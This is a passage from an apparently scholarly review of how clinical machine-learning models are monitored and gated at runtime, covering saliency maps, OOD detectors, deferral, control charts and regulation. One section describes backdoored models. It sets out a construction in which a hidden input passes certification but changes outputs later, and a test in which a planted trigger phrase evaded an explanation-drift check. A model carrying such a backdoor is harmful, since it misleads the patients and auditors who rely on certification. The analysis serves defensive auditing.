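Both works illustrate this with a model that adds two variables. Suppose they are blood tests. In the training data, the first test's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the second's from 1 to 2. At a new hospital, the two ranges are swapped. The sum has the same distribution as before, from 1 to 3, so monitoring only the predictions will not reveal the change. However, the average SHAP value rises from 0 to +1 for the first test and falls from 0 to −1 for the second.

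A monitor that compared the raw test results would also have detected the swap. But one that compares SHAP values should raise fewer irrelevant alarms, because it can ignore changes in variables the model doesn't use.

Explanations can change without the predictions getting worse. In this example, the outcome at the new hospital still equals the sum of the two tests plus some noise, so the model is as accurate as before. It is more dangerous when the predictions get worse and the explanations don't change. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with the same test results, the model's predictions become wrong, but the SHAP values stay the same because they depend only on the model and its inputs.

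GAIA (Chen et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to single inputs. It treats abnormal gradient-based attributions as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), so it is another OOD detector and does not identify wrong predictions.

### 303,768 decisions

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested the claim about single patients directly in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

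A runtime check can't use a radiologist's outline of the disease, since nobody has drawn one yet. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, which they call anatomical enrichment:

*E* = [Σ_{*u* in *R*} *L*(*u*) / Σ_{*u* in Ω} *L*(*u*)] / (|*R*| / |Ω|)

Here *L*(*u*) is the heat at pixel *u*, Ω is the whole image, and *R* is a region that software automatically draws around the lungs and heart. If *R* fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, *E* = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives *E* = 1. Dividing by the area adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

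The comparison was with the model's confidence, measured mainly by the margin, which is the distance between the output and the decision threshold. A second signal was how much the output changed when the software mirrored the X-ray. Before the analysis, the researchers set out three hypotheses:

- Maps for the same finding would concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital.
- Maps for wrong positive calls would concentrate less on the chest than maps for right ones.
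- Adding enrichment to confidence would improve failure detection at a new hospital.

The hypothesis about new hospitals held for the convolutional network. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and didn't become more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's maps became more concentrated in some cases and less concentrated in others. A monitor could therefore detect the move to a new hospital, as the work on explanation shift would suggest, but the direction of the change didn't show whether the decisions had become less reliable.

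The other two hypotheses concern errors. The table gives the AUROC for separating true positives from false positives, and the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to the two confidence signals.

| Model | Site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
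| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, and enrichment was close to chance almost everywhere. Adding enrichment to confidence never helped much, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

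In Hanoi, the exception, enrichment did carry information about the convolutional network's errors, yet adding it made failure detection worse. The researchers had fitted the formula for combining the signals on NIH patients, where, among equally confident calls, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The formula therefore treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, so a check that a vendor had calibrated before release would have adjusted its error estimates in the wrong direction. Refitting the formula with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction but still did not reliably improve failure detection.

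Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, the convolutional network made 195 positive calls for infiltration, a vague term for a hazy area in the lung. Only 58 X-rays had that label, so at least 137 of those calls were wrong. Maps for infiltration also had low enrichment, with a median of 1.33 versus 1.94 for an enlarged heart. Low enrichment was therefore partly a sign of a finding that the model often got wrong, but it didn't show which calls for that finding were wrong. Within single findings, enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for this network, while the margin did so in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 combinations and the margin in 18.

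In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive calls were false. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every call. However, selecting by confidence margin would also set aside about a third of the correct positive calls in Hanoi.

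Among findings that the convolutional network called absent, higher enrichment was a sign of error, because its maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for truly absent ones. The missed findings were near misses, with strong evidence that fell short of the threshold, and the margin already reflects that. With labelled cases from the new hospital, adding enrichment still improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and new site. Chapagai and colleagues think such cases are better used to reset thresholds. At Stanford, the NIH threshold cut the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs from 42.4% to 0.8%, although it still ranked patients well.

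Grad-CAM does not seem to be the problem. Its maps passed the weight-scrambling test for both models, and enrichment computed from LIME and SHAP also went from chance or below at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi for the convolutional network. A better explanation is that a confident false call comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest whether the call is right or wrong. For the convolutional network, the map is also only a rearrangement of the class score.

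The study's main limitation is that it reduces each map to one coarse number. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive calls had an enrichment below 1, so almost every map counted as anatomically plausible. If the network reports a nodule and the heat lies over the wrong lung, the map can score as well as one that marks a real nodule. Scoring each map against a region specific to the finding, or measuring disagreement between explanation methods, might work better. The NIH labels also came from automated reading of radiology reports, so some of the calls counted as false there were probably right. No radiologists took part, so the study doesn't show whether a person looking at the maps would have spotted errors that the score didn't reveal.

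### Two models that look identical until deployment

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that checking a model's predictions before use can never be enough, and that the explanation needs a separate check. Their proof covers any measure computed from the inputs, true labels and model outputs in the certification data, the cases used to approve the model. These measures include accuracy, calibration and coverage (the share of cases in which a set of possible answers contains the right one).

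The proof builds two models. Take a sound model with score *s*(*x*), and add an input *v* that is 0 for every patient in the certification data. It could be the code for a device that the hospital hasn't bought yet. The second model's score is

*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* *v*(*x*)

where *W* is a large number. As long as *v* is 0, the two models give every patient the same output, so every measure in the covered class must agree. When the device arrives, *v* becomes 1 for some patients. With *W* = 8, a patient whose score was −3 now gets +5, and the predicted risk jumps from 5% to 99%.

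The models do differ in their sensitivity profile, which records how strongly the score responds to each input on average. Shakhovska and colleagues define explanation fidelity as

*F* = 1 − *D*(*φ*, *φ*₀)

where *φ* is the model's profile, *φ*₀ is a reference profile, and *D* is a distance between 0 and 1. If the sound model supplies the reference, its fidelity is 1, and a large *W* pushes the second model's fidelity towards 0. In their numerical version, both models had an accuracy of 0.824 on the certification data, but the second had a fidelity of 0.19. Once the hidden input became active, its accuracy fell to 0.409.

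The theorem is correct, and it means that a vendor can't rule out a hidden dependence by reporting better accuracy or calibration on the same data, however carefully it measures them. The result also holds if the input varies slightly instead of staying at exactly 0. In one such test, the models' coverage differed by less than 0.005 while the gap in fidelity stayed near 0.4.

How much this matters for a hospital depends on the proof's premises. The proof shows that such a pair of models can exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues say they don't claim that deployed models typically contain such an input. They see planted backdoors as real counterparts, along with misleading features that are rare in the certification data but common later.

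Shakhovska and colleagues also conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's internals. For closed products, they suggest audits by the vendor or a third party. But in this example, a tester could set *v* to 1 in a few records and rerun the model without access to its weights. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the altered records aren't certification data. The hard part is knowing which input to alter. A rule that flags unknown codes would also catch the new device on the first day, and Shakhovska and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't cover detectors that run during deployment.

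The reference profile is the premise that deserves the most suspicion. "Fidelity" here means similarity to an already trusted profile, not faithfulness. If the reference model relied on the metal token, an exact copy of it would have perfect fidelity, so somebody has to establish by other means that the reference model is sound.

Shakhovska and colleagues combine the two kinds of check in what they call a competence envelope, the set of operating conditions in which both pass. In their experiments, coverage had to be at least 0.88, and the drift of the profile from its reference, *S* = 1 − cos(*φ*, *φ*₀), could be at most 0.20. Most of the tests used social media posts. In one, an attacker planted a rare phrase in the training messages of a model that predicts which Telegram posts people will forward widely. The attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, even as accuracy on validation data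 rose from 73% to 89%. The drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below the limit. Training on only 300 messages, with no attack, produced a drift of 0.33, so the explanation check would have rejected that model while passing the attacked one.

In another test, on a small language model, the explanation check missed a planted phrase because the researchers had computed the explanations on clean messages, which don't contain the phrase. The study by Adebayo and colleagues had the same problem with X-rays that lacked hospital tags.

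This does not contradict the X-ray study, because the theorem compares two models, not two patients. In the construction, the faulty model is equally sensitive to *v* for every patient, so an alarm based on this sensitivity would have an AUROC of 0.5 for finding wrong predictions. SHAP would give *v* an attribution of 0 until the new code appeared, and would then single out the patients who have the code, just as the rule about unknown codes would. The theorem is therefore a good argument for auditing a model's structure before approving it, but it gives no reason to think that one patient's heatmap can detect an error.

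### A verifier for optical networks

*Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from outside medicine that uses explanations to accept or defer single predictions, and its results look impressive. The verifier checks a model that predicts whether a signal will arrive in good condition after travelling a planned path through a fibre network. The most harmful error is to approve a bad path. The verifier takes the most uncertain predictions, computes SHAP values for each, and applies two rules.

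The coherence rule requires the sum of the four largest attributions to be positive if the model approved the path and negative if it rejected it. The physics rule requires at least one of the leading variables to be a known cause of signal loss, such as path length. It also requires that an unusually long path not count in favour of approval. If a prediction breaks either rule, the system defers it to a person or a cautious fallback.

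Ayoub and colleagues compared this with deferring every uncertain prediction:

| Dataset and share inspected | Method | Reduction in false-approval rate | Loss of automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2% | Defer all uncertain predictions | 79.1% | 2.06% |
| First, 2% | Verifier | 83.5% | 0.55% |
| Second, 5% | Defer all uncertain predictions | 78.9% | 5.06% |
| Second, 5% | Verifier | 80.9% | 1.81% |

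The verifier looks better in both respects. The physics rule would be hard to copy in medicine because a longer fibre always weakens the signal, whereas a patient's blood pressure can be dangerous when it is too high or too low. But the coherence rule needs no medical knowledge, so a hospital might be tempted to adopt it.

The arithmetic of SHAP suggests a simpler reason for the verifier's success. Suppose most paths are good, with an average prediction of 0.90 and an approval threshold of 0.50. An approval at 0.55 is 0.35 below the average, so its attributions sum to −0.35. The four largest will usually have a negative sum too, which makes the verifier defer the approval. A rejection at 0.45 also has a negative sum, but that counts as coherent for a rejection, so it tends to pass. In these conditions, the coherence rule mostly just defers uncertain approvals.

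The published error rates imply that good paths did predominate, at roughly 93% of the first dataset and 75% of the second. Deferring all uncertain predictions cut the rate at which the model wrongly rejected good paths by more than 95% in both comparisons. The verifier slightly raised that rate, which is what we would expect if it deferred almost only approvals. A rule that deferred every uncertain approval would catch every false approval that the verifier caught, without computing any explanations. Ayoub and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so we can't tell from their results whether the explanations contributed anything.

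## How would both checks run in a clinic?

A hospital can run its checks in sequence, as a gate between the scanner and the doctor, so that the software shows a model's output only for cases that pass. The order matters because some checks give misleading results unless others have run first.

### One scan through the gate

Suppose a 71-year-old woman has a chest X-ray, and the hospital's system sends the film to the adult pneumonia model. The software applies eligibility rules first because they are exact and quick to run. It confirms that the file describes a frontal chest film of an adult, taken on a scanner that the vendor has tested. A hospital could enforce the limits on IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the same way. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the FDA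 authorised it for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease.

When the file already records the fact being checked, such as the patient's age, a rule works better than a statistical detector. Zamzmi and colleagues tested a detector that flagged 89.4% of children's chest X-rays and passed 89.1% of adults'. The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, reports a lower sensitivity of 85.4%. Even with the higher figure, in a queue of 1,000 films with 20 from children, the detector would stop about 18 of the children's films and 107 of the adults'. An age rule would stop all 20 children's films and none of the adults', as long as the recorded ages are right.

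The clinic checks image quality next, while the patient is still in the room and staff can retake the image. The quality check in IDx-DR has separate detectors for the visible area of the retina, focus, colour balance and exposure. Within seconds, the operator learns whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. An OOD detector might also react to a blurred image, but its score wouldn't show what to fix.

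The OOD score comes next, and then the model runs. Confidence has to be checked after the OOD score because vendors learn how confidence relates to error from cases similar to the training data, and on other cases a model can be wrong with high confidence. Suppose the woman's film is similar to the training data and the model gives a probability of 0.62, just above the 0.60 threshold for a positive result.

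The last check applies only if the product displays a heatmap. The software runs the test described earlier, which hides the highlighted region and 19 random ones. If the highlighted region matters no more than the others, the software should remove the heatmap and keep the prediction. A failed test is evidence against the heatmap, but nobody has shown that it indicates a wrong diagnosis.

| Result | Action |
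|---|---|
| The file breaks an eligibility rule | Withhold the output; send the scan for ordinary reading with the label "not assessed" |
| Poor image | Ask for a retake; withhold if the retake fails too |
| OOD alarm | Withhold the output; send the scan to a second reader |
| Small margin | Show the output with a warning, or send the scan to a second reader |
| Heatmap no better than random regions | Show the output without the heatmap |
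| No problem found | Show the output |

The woman's film would therefore reach the radiologist with a warning that the result is borderline. Whatever action the software takes, it should log the scores, thresholds, scanner and software versions, and later the final diagnosis. If a withheld scan is usable, the software should still run the model on it and store the output where no doctor sees it. Otherwise the hospital could not tell whether its alarms stop wrong outputs or correct ones.

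All these steps can run on every case. Tests that scramble the weights or retrain the model belong before release and after each update. Measuring calibration, accuracy within patient groups, and the gate's false-alarm rate requires many cases with known answers, so these measurements suit periodic audits.

A check can also break down. If the file lacks an age or the OOD software crashes, the gate should treat the case as not passed and show this on the screen, because a blank result can look like a normal one. On a triage list, the scan also needs a safe place in the queue, or a child with a brain haemorrhage could wait as long as in the Royal College of Radiologists' example. A detector stuck on one low score is harder to notice, because it raises no alarms and so seems to be working normally. Staff could catch this by sending a knee X-ray through the chest gate every morning and checking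 that it is flagged.

### The alarm load

Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans are outside the training context. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly stops 5% of the other 980 raises 18 + 49 = 67 alarms. Only 27% of those alarms are for scans outside the training context, and 2 such scans get through.

Raising the threshold reduces the work but lets more unfamiliar scans through. The table assumes that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scans follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, in which case this detector has an AUROC of about 0.98.

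| Share of familiar scans stopped | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Unfamiliar scans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% | 1 |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 45% | 4 |
| 1% | 15 | 10 | 60% | 5 |

AUROC doesn't help a hospital choose between these rows, because it summarises every threshold at once. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, make this point about failure detection and propose choosing the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient:

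MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and false alarms, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of cases the detector rightly and wrongly lets through. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. In the table it rises from 0.48 in the 5% row to about 0.65 in the 1% row, so choosing between these thresholds by the coefficient would mean missing 5 unfamiliar scans instead of 2. That may suit a tool that only sorts a worklist, where a doctor reads every scan anyway. It would be a poor choice for a screening tool that works without a doctor, where the harm from a missed scan should decide the threshold.

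Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a weak detector. Gutbrod and colleagues found that ViM had an AUROC of 0.60 on tumour cells from other scanners. Under the same assumptions, a detector like that would raise the same 49 false alarms but only 2 correct ones.

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches scans that the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of unfamiliar scans, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

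0.1 × 0.1 + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9

With *ρ* = 0, both detectors miss 1% of the 20 unfamiliar scans, or 0.2 scans on average. With *ρ* = 0.5 they both miss 1.1 on average, and with *ρ* = 1 they both miss 2, as before. False alarms would rise from 49 to about 96 if the two detectors made them independently. The Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour distance computed from the same features are likely to miss the same scans, because neither detects an unfamiliar scan whose features look ordinary. An age rule has much less in common with either distance.

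Each step of a gate also increases the total share of scans stopped. If 4% of scans fail the quality check, 6.7% of the rest set off the OOD alarm, and 10% of what remains have low confidence, the gate stops 19% of all scans.

### Quality gates in eye screening

The best evidence of how an input gate affects patients comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. In the American trial of IDx-DR, the system rejected the images of 33 (4%) of the 852 patients who had a complete expert grading, even after retakes. About 65% of patients had usable images on the first attempt, but nearly 20% needed three retries, and 23.6% needed eye drops to widen their pupils.

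Ten of the 33 rejected patients (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of those whose images passed, so how a clinic handles rejected patients affects how well the whole system works. The system detected 173 of the 198 diseased patients with usable images, a sensitivity of 87%. If the clinic sends the rejected patients home, sensitivity across all the diseased patients falls to 83%. If it refers all 33 to an eye doctor, sensitivity is 88%, but 23 of those referrals are unnecessary.

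Rejection was much more common at the German diabetes hospital studied in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), where staff used no eye drops and did not retake rejected images. Of 875 patients, the system rejected the images of 26.1%, and staff couldn't obtain any images for another 10.5%. Patients whose images were rejected had a mean age of 61, compared with 46 for patients with a result. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, who were among those most in need of a diagnosis, 37% had no full set of images and so got no result.

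Most of these rejections were justified. Only 5.1% of the available images were readable to ophthalmologists but rejected by the system. Better photography helped reduce rejections. The share of one medical student's patients who were rejected fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system for the same disease. They found that clinics with limited resources struggled to produce images that met the system's quality threshold. MIT Technology Review, reporting on the study in April 2020, said the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose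 images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work.

Some nurses tried to retake or edit rejected images, including ones they believed showed no disease. Editing is risky because a brighter or sharper picture may pass the quality check without adding information about the retina. The clinics also needed an internet connection to run the model. At one clinic, a slow connection limited the nurses to screening 10 patients in the first two hours.

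In another Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Checking every image protects patients whether or not the gate works, but it saves no specialist time. Of the study's 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

Ungradable images predate AI, and waiting for the next screening doesn't always solve the problem. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy and 28.4% still had no readable image. Patients stopped by a gate therefore need an alternative, such as a direct eye examination, as well as a repeat photograph.

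### Letting software choose the reader

For a readable scan, a hospital may want to know whether the model or a doctor is more likely to be right. A learned deferral system estimates this from past cases with a recorded model score, doctor's reading and true answer. The table gives invented results for three ranges of model scores.

| Model's score | Share of scans | Model correct | Doctor correct | Who decides |
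|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 60% | 98% | 96% | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 25% | 70% | 85% | Doctor |
| Above 0.7 | 15% | 93% | 91% | Model |

The doctor alone would be right on 92.5% of scans and the model alone on about 90%. Together they reach 94%, and the doctor reads only a quarter of the scans.

CoDoC, a deferral system for medical diagnosis, also uses the model's confidence to combine the model's strengths with the doctor's. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies this idea to liver fibrosis, a scarring that doctors grade in stages. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early fibrosis. A separate decision model chose between them and cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. The combined system scored 0.92 on a version of AUROC for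 ordered stages when tested on patients from the original source, and 0.86 to 0.87 on patients from other sources.

The comparison between doctor and model holds only for patients like those in the past cases. At a new hospital, a score of 0.1 may come with many more errors than it did in the past cases, and the system would still not send those scans to the doctor. This is a strong reason to run the OOD check before deferral. The hospital also needs to test the model on its own patients, because an OOD detector can miss a change that matters.

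### Contracts for patient records

Programmers sometimes specify conditions that software must meet and have the computer check them while the software runs. Ahmed (2025), in *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI*, applies this practice to models that predict how long a patient will stay in hospital. Preconditions cover the input, such as whether the data are intact and match the time of the prediction. Postconditions cover the output, including which values are allowed and how many alerts the model may raise. Invariants cover properties such as calibration and fairness between groups of patients.

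Some of these conditions can stop a single prediction, such as one that gives a stay of minus two days. Others apply only across many patients. For example, a limit of 50 alerts per 1,000 patients would rule out a detector that raises 67, however accurate its scores are.

Ahmed tested the contracts on existing hospital records. On data from several hospitals, the model's average error was acceptable, but its prediction intervals contained the true length of stay far less often than they should have. In another case, well-calibrated probabilities produced too many alerts. Simple changes, such as wider intervals or a different threshold, often fixed these violations without increasing the average error. The study used simple models and past patients' records, so it shows that contracts can expose hidden faults but not that they improve care.

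### Charts for gradual change

Control charts come from statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The simplest chart flags any value outside *μ* ± 3*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation under normal conditions.

If the scores for familiar images are Gaussian, only 0.27% of them fall outside three-sigma limits. But when Zamzmi and colleagues tested their detector on CT images, its most accurate version wrongly flagged about 15% of familiar images with a three-sigma limit. A hospital should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own familiar scans instead of assuming it will be 0.27%. It also needs separate limits for daily averages, because the average of 100 independent scores has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score.

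A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small deviations that the simpler chart ignores. For a rise in the daily average *x*ₜ, it computes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. A second sum detects falls. Common settings are *k* = *σ*/2, which keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and *h* = 4*σ*.

Suppose new scanner software raises the daily average by one standard deviation. The CUSUM total then grows by about 0.5*σ* a day and takes roughly eight days to pass its limit. On the three-sigma chart, each day has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the average wait is about 44 days. But CUSUM also gives more false alarms. With independent Gaussian values and no real change, it raises one about every 168 days, compared with every 370 days for the three-sigma chart.

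Charts of the input can't show whether diagnoses have become worse, so audits also need the doctors' readings. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the rate of disagreement between a tool and its readers rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases. Such a rise could easily be chance if each audit has 100 cases, but probably isn't if each has 300.

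A software update calls for an audit even if the monitoring charts show no change. The College describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT. The old and new versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of scans, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

### Re-tuning a threshold locally

After a software upgrade like the one that disrupted the breast-screening tool described earlier, the quickest fix is to choose the threshold that restores the old recall rate, which requires no labelled cases. But the recall rate can be stable even if the disease has become more or less common, or the model no longer ranks patients well. The hospital should therefore also check sensitivity on labelled cases from the new software. In the College's example, the recalibrated tool remained highly sensitive to cancers found at screening and to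 those that appeared between screening rounds.

Re-tuning an OOD detector can make it accept images on which the diagnostic model has not been shown to work. After a scanner change, the detector may flag nearly every image, and a hospital can stop the alerts by adding the new images to the set the detector treats as familiar. The hospital should first test the model on images from the new scanner and re-tune the detector only if the model passes.

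The same order applies to new cameras. The makers of IDx-DR kept essentially the same quality check when they moved to a cheaper handheld camera, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The new camera takes one image of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The makers tested the system with the new camera at eight American primary care sites, and those results are a better basis for using it with that camera than the old camera's results.

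### What rules and guidance require

Rules and professional guidance mostly call for monitoring and information, not an automatic check on each patient. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that British departments name a person responsible for monitoring, audit outputs against pathology or patient outcomes where possible, and train staff to recognise when to overrule a tool. It doesn't recommend an OOD detector or a faithfulness test for each scan. Its guidance is advisory, but it cites a legal duty to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the version in use. The inventory helps staff connect a sudden change in results with a software update.

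*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to the safety documents that England's health service already requires. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and the framework is not NHS policy. The framework has five checkpoints, from identifying hazards before release to monitoring whether explanations drift during use. Explanations of individual cases would be used as evidence during testing, not to decide whether to use the model's output for each patient. One checkpoint checks whether the model's reasoning agrees with clinical expectations, which measures plausibility. Without a faithfulness test, a convincing but false heatmap could enter the safety file as evidence that the model is sound.

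In the United States, a vendor can agree a plan with the FDA for later changes to a product. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) summarises what the plan describes: the changes, how the vendor will test them and what their effects may be. Drift in the data can trigger a change, and a change that extends the product to a new population may need a new application. These conditions apply to the model and its updates and are not a general requirement to check every case. The FDA has authorised IDx-DR, which has a per-case quality gate, and the trial behind that decision measured how often the system could give a result. The control charts by Zamzmi and colleagues are research by FDA scientists, not an FDA requirement.

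The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a per-case check. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively during use, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and resilience to errors. Johnsen and colleagues present their detector as a way to support this oversight, but as they describe the two articles, neither requires a detector. Article 13 covers information for users, and Article 72 covers monitoring after release.

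These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the European Commission's original proposal, the later date was for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. A maker of diagnostic software should therefore probably plan for August 2028, after confirming that the final text kept this division.

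Hospitals can set stricter terms before then. Kelly suggests that vendors promise, among other things, that a system will show more uncertainty on unfamiliar patients and defer to a person when appropriate. The hospital would verify this every year and after each update or change in its patients. If the measures of uncertainty differed materially from their values at approval, the vendor would have to retrain or retest the model, and the hospital could suspend it.

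## Do warnings and heatmaps help clinicians catch errors?

Warnings and heatmaps protect patients only if they help clinicians make better decisions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps do so in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present.

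### A biased model with its bias on display

Each clinician first assessed two cases unaided, then six with a model's ratings. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray. Unaided accuracy was 73%, according to The Hospitalist, which also reports the change under each condition.

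| Ratings from | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The heatmaps offset about a fifth of the damage from the biased model, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they had unaided. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

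The researchers had made the fault easy to see. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Like a heatmap that highlights a metal token, these maps were implausible but informative, and should alarm a reader. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice the fault and stop relying on the model. The study was an online survey of clinicians who treat these patients, so radiologists at work might do better. But real heatmaps will rarely show a shortcut so clearly.

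### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure at least three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how much clinicians say they trust a system, how often their decisions match its output, and how accurate their decisions are when the output is wrong. A safeguard needs to improve accuracy when the output is wrong, but higher trust or agreement can reduce that accuracy.

Trust is the easiest outcome to raise. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies. That trust may have little to do with the quality of the explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, on images where clinicians and the system gave the same diagnosis, clinicians' trust correlated only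 weakly (0.087) with how much the system's reasons overlapped with their own. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, most trusted the explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, but a different type, which let them check individual lesions, helped them find local errors.

An experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, showed that an explanation can speed up agreement with AI advice. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was wrong for two of them. One group saw boxes around the supposed evidence, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with example X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% and 26.1%,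 a difference that could easily be chance.

Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, although they didn't rate it as significantly more useful. Radiologists had prepared the boxes, and the confidence shown beside them was a random number between 65% and 94%. The boxes therefore contained no information about how a model had reached its answer, and their plausibility alone was enough to speed up agreement. Every physician saw one of the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

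The main positive result on accuracy comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% in the group that saw only the model's output and 83.8% in the group that also saw heatmaps. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points. Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is sensitivity, the whole gain came from specificity, which would have risen from about 68% to 77%.

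Another experiment found almost no gain from adding a saliency map to a model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and saliency map, and this last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

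Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A lung lesion has a definite location, so a radiologist can check whether there is one in the area the heatmap highlights. Diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure also requires the patient's history and blood tests, which a heatmap on the X-ray doesn't show.

### Following wrong advice

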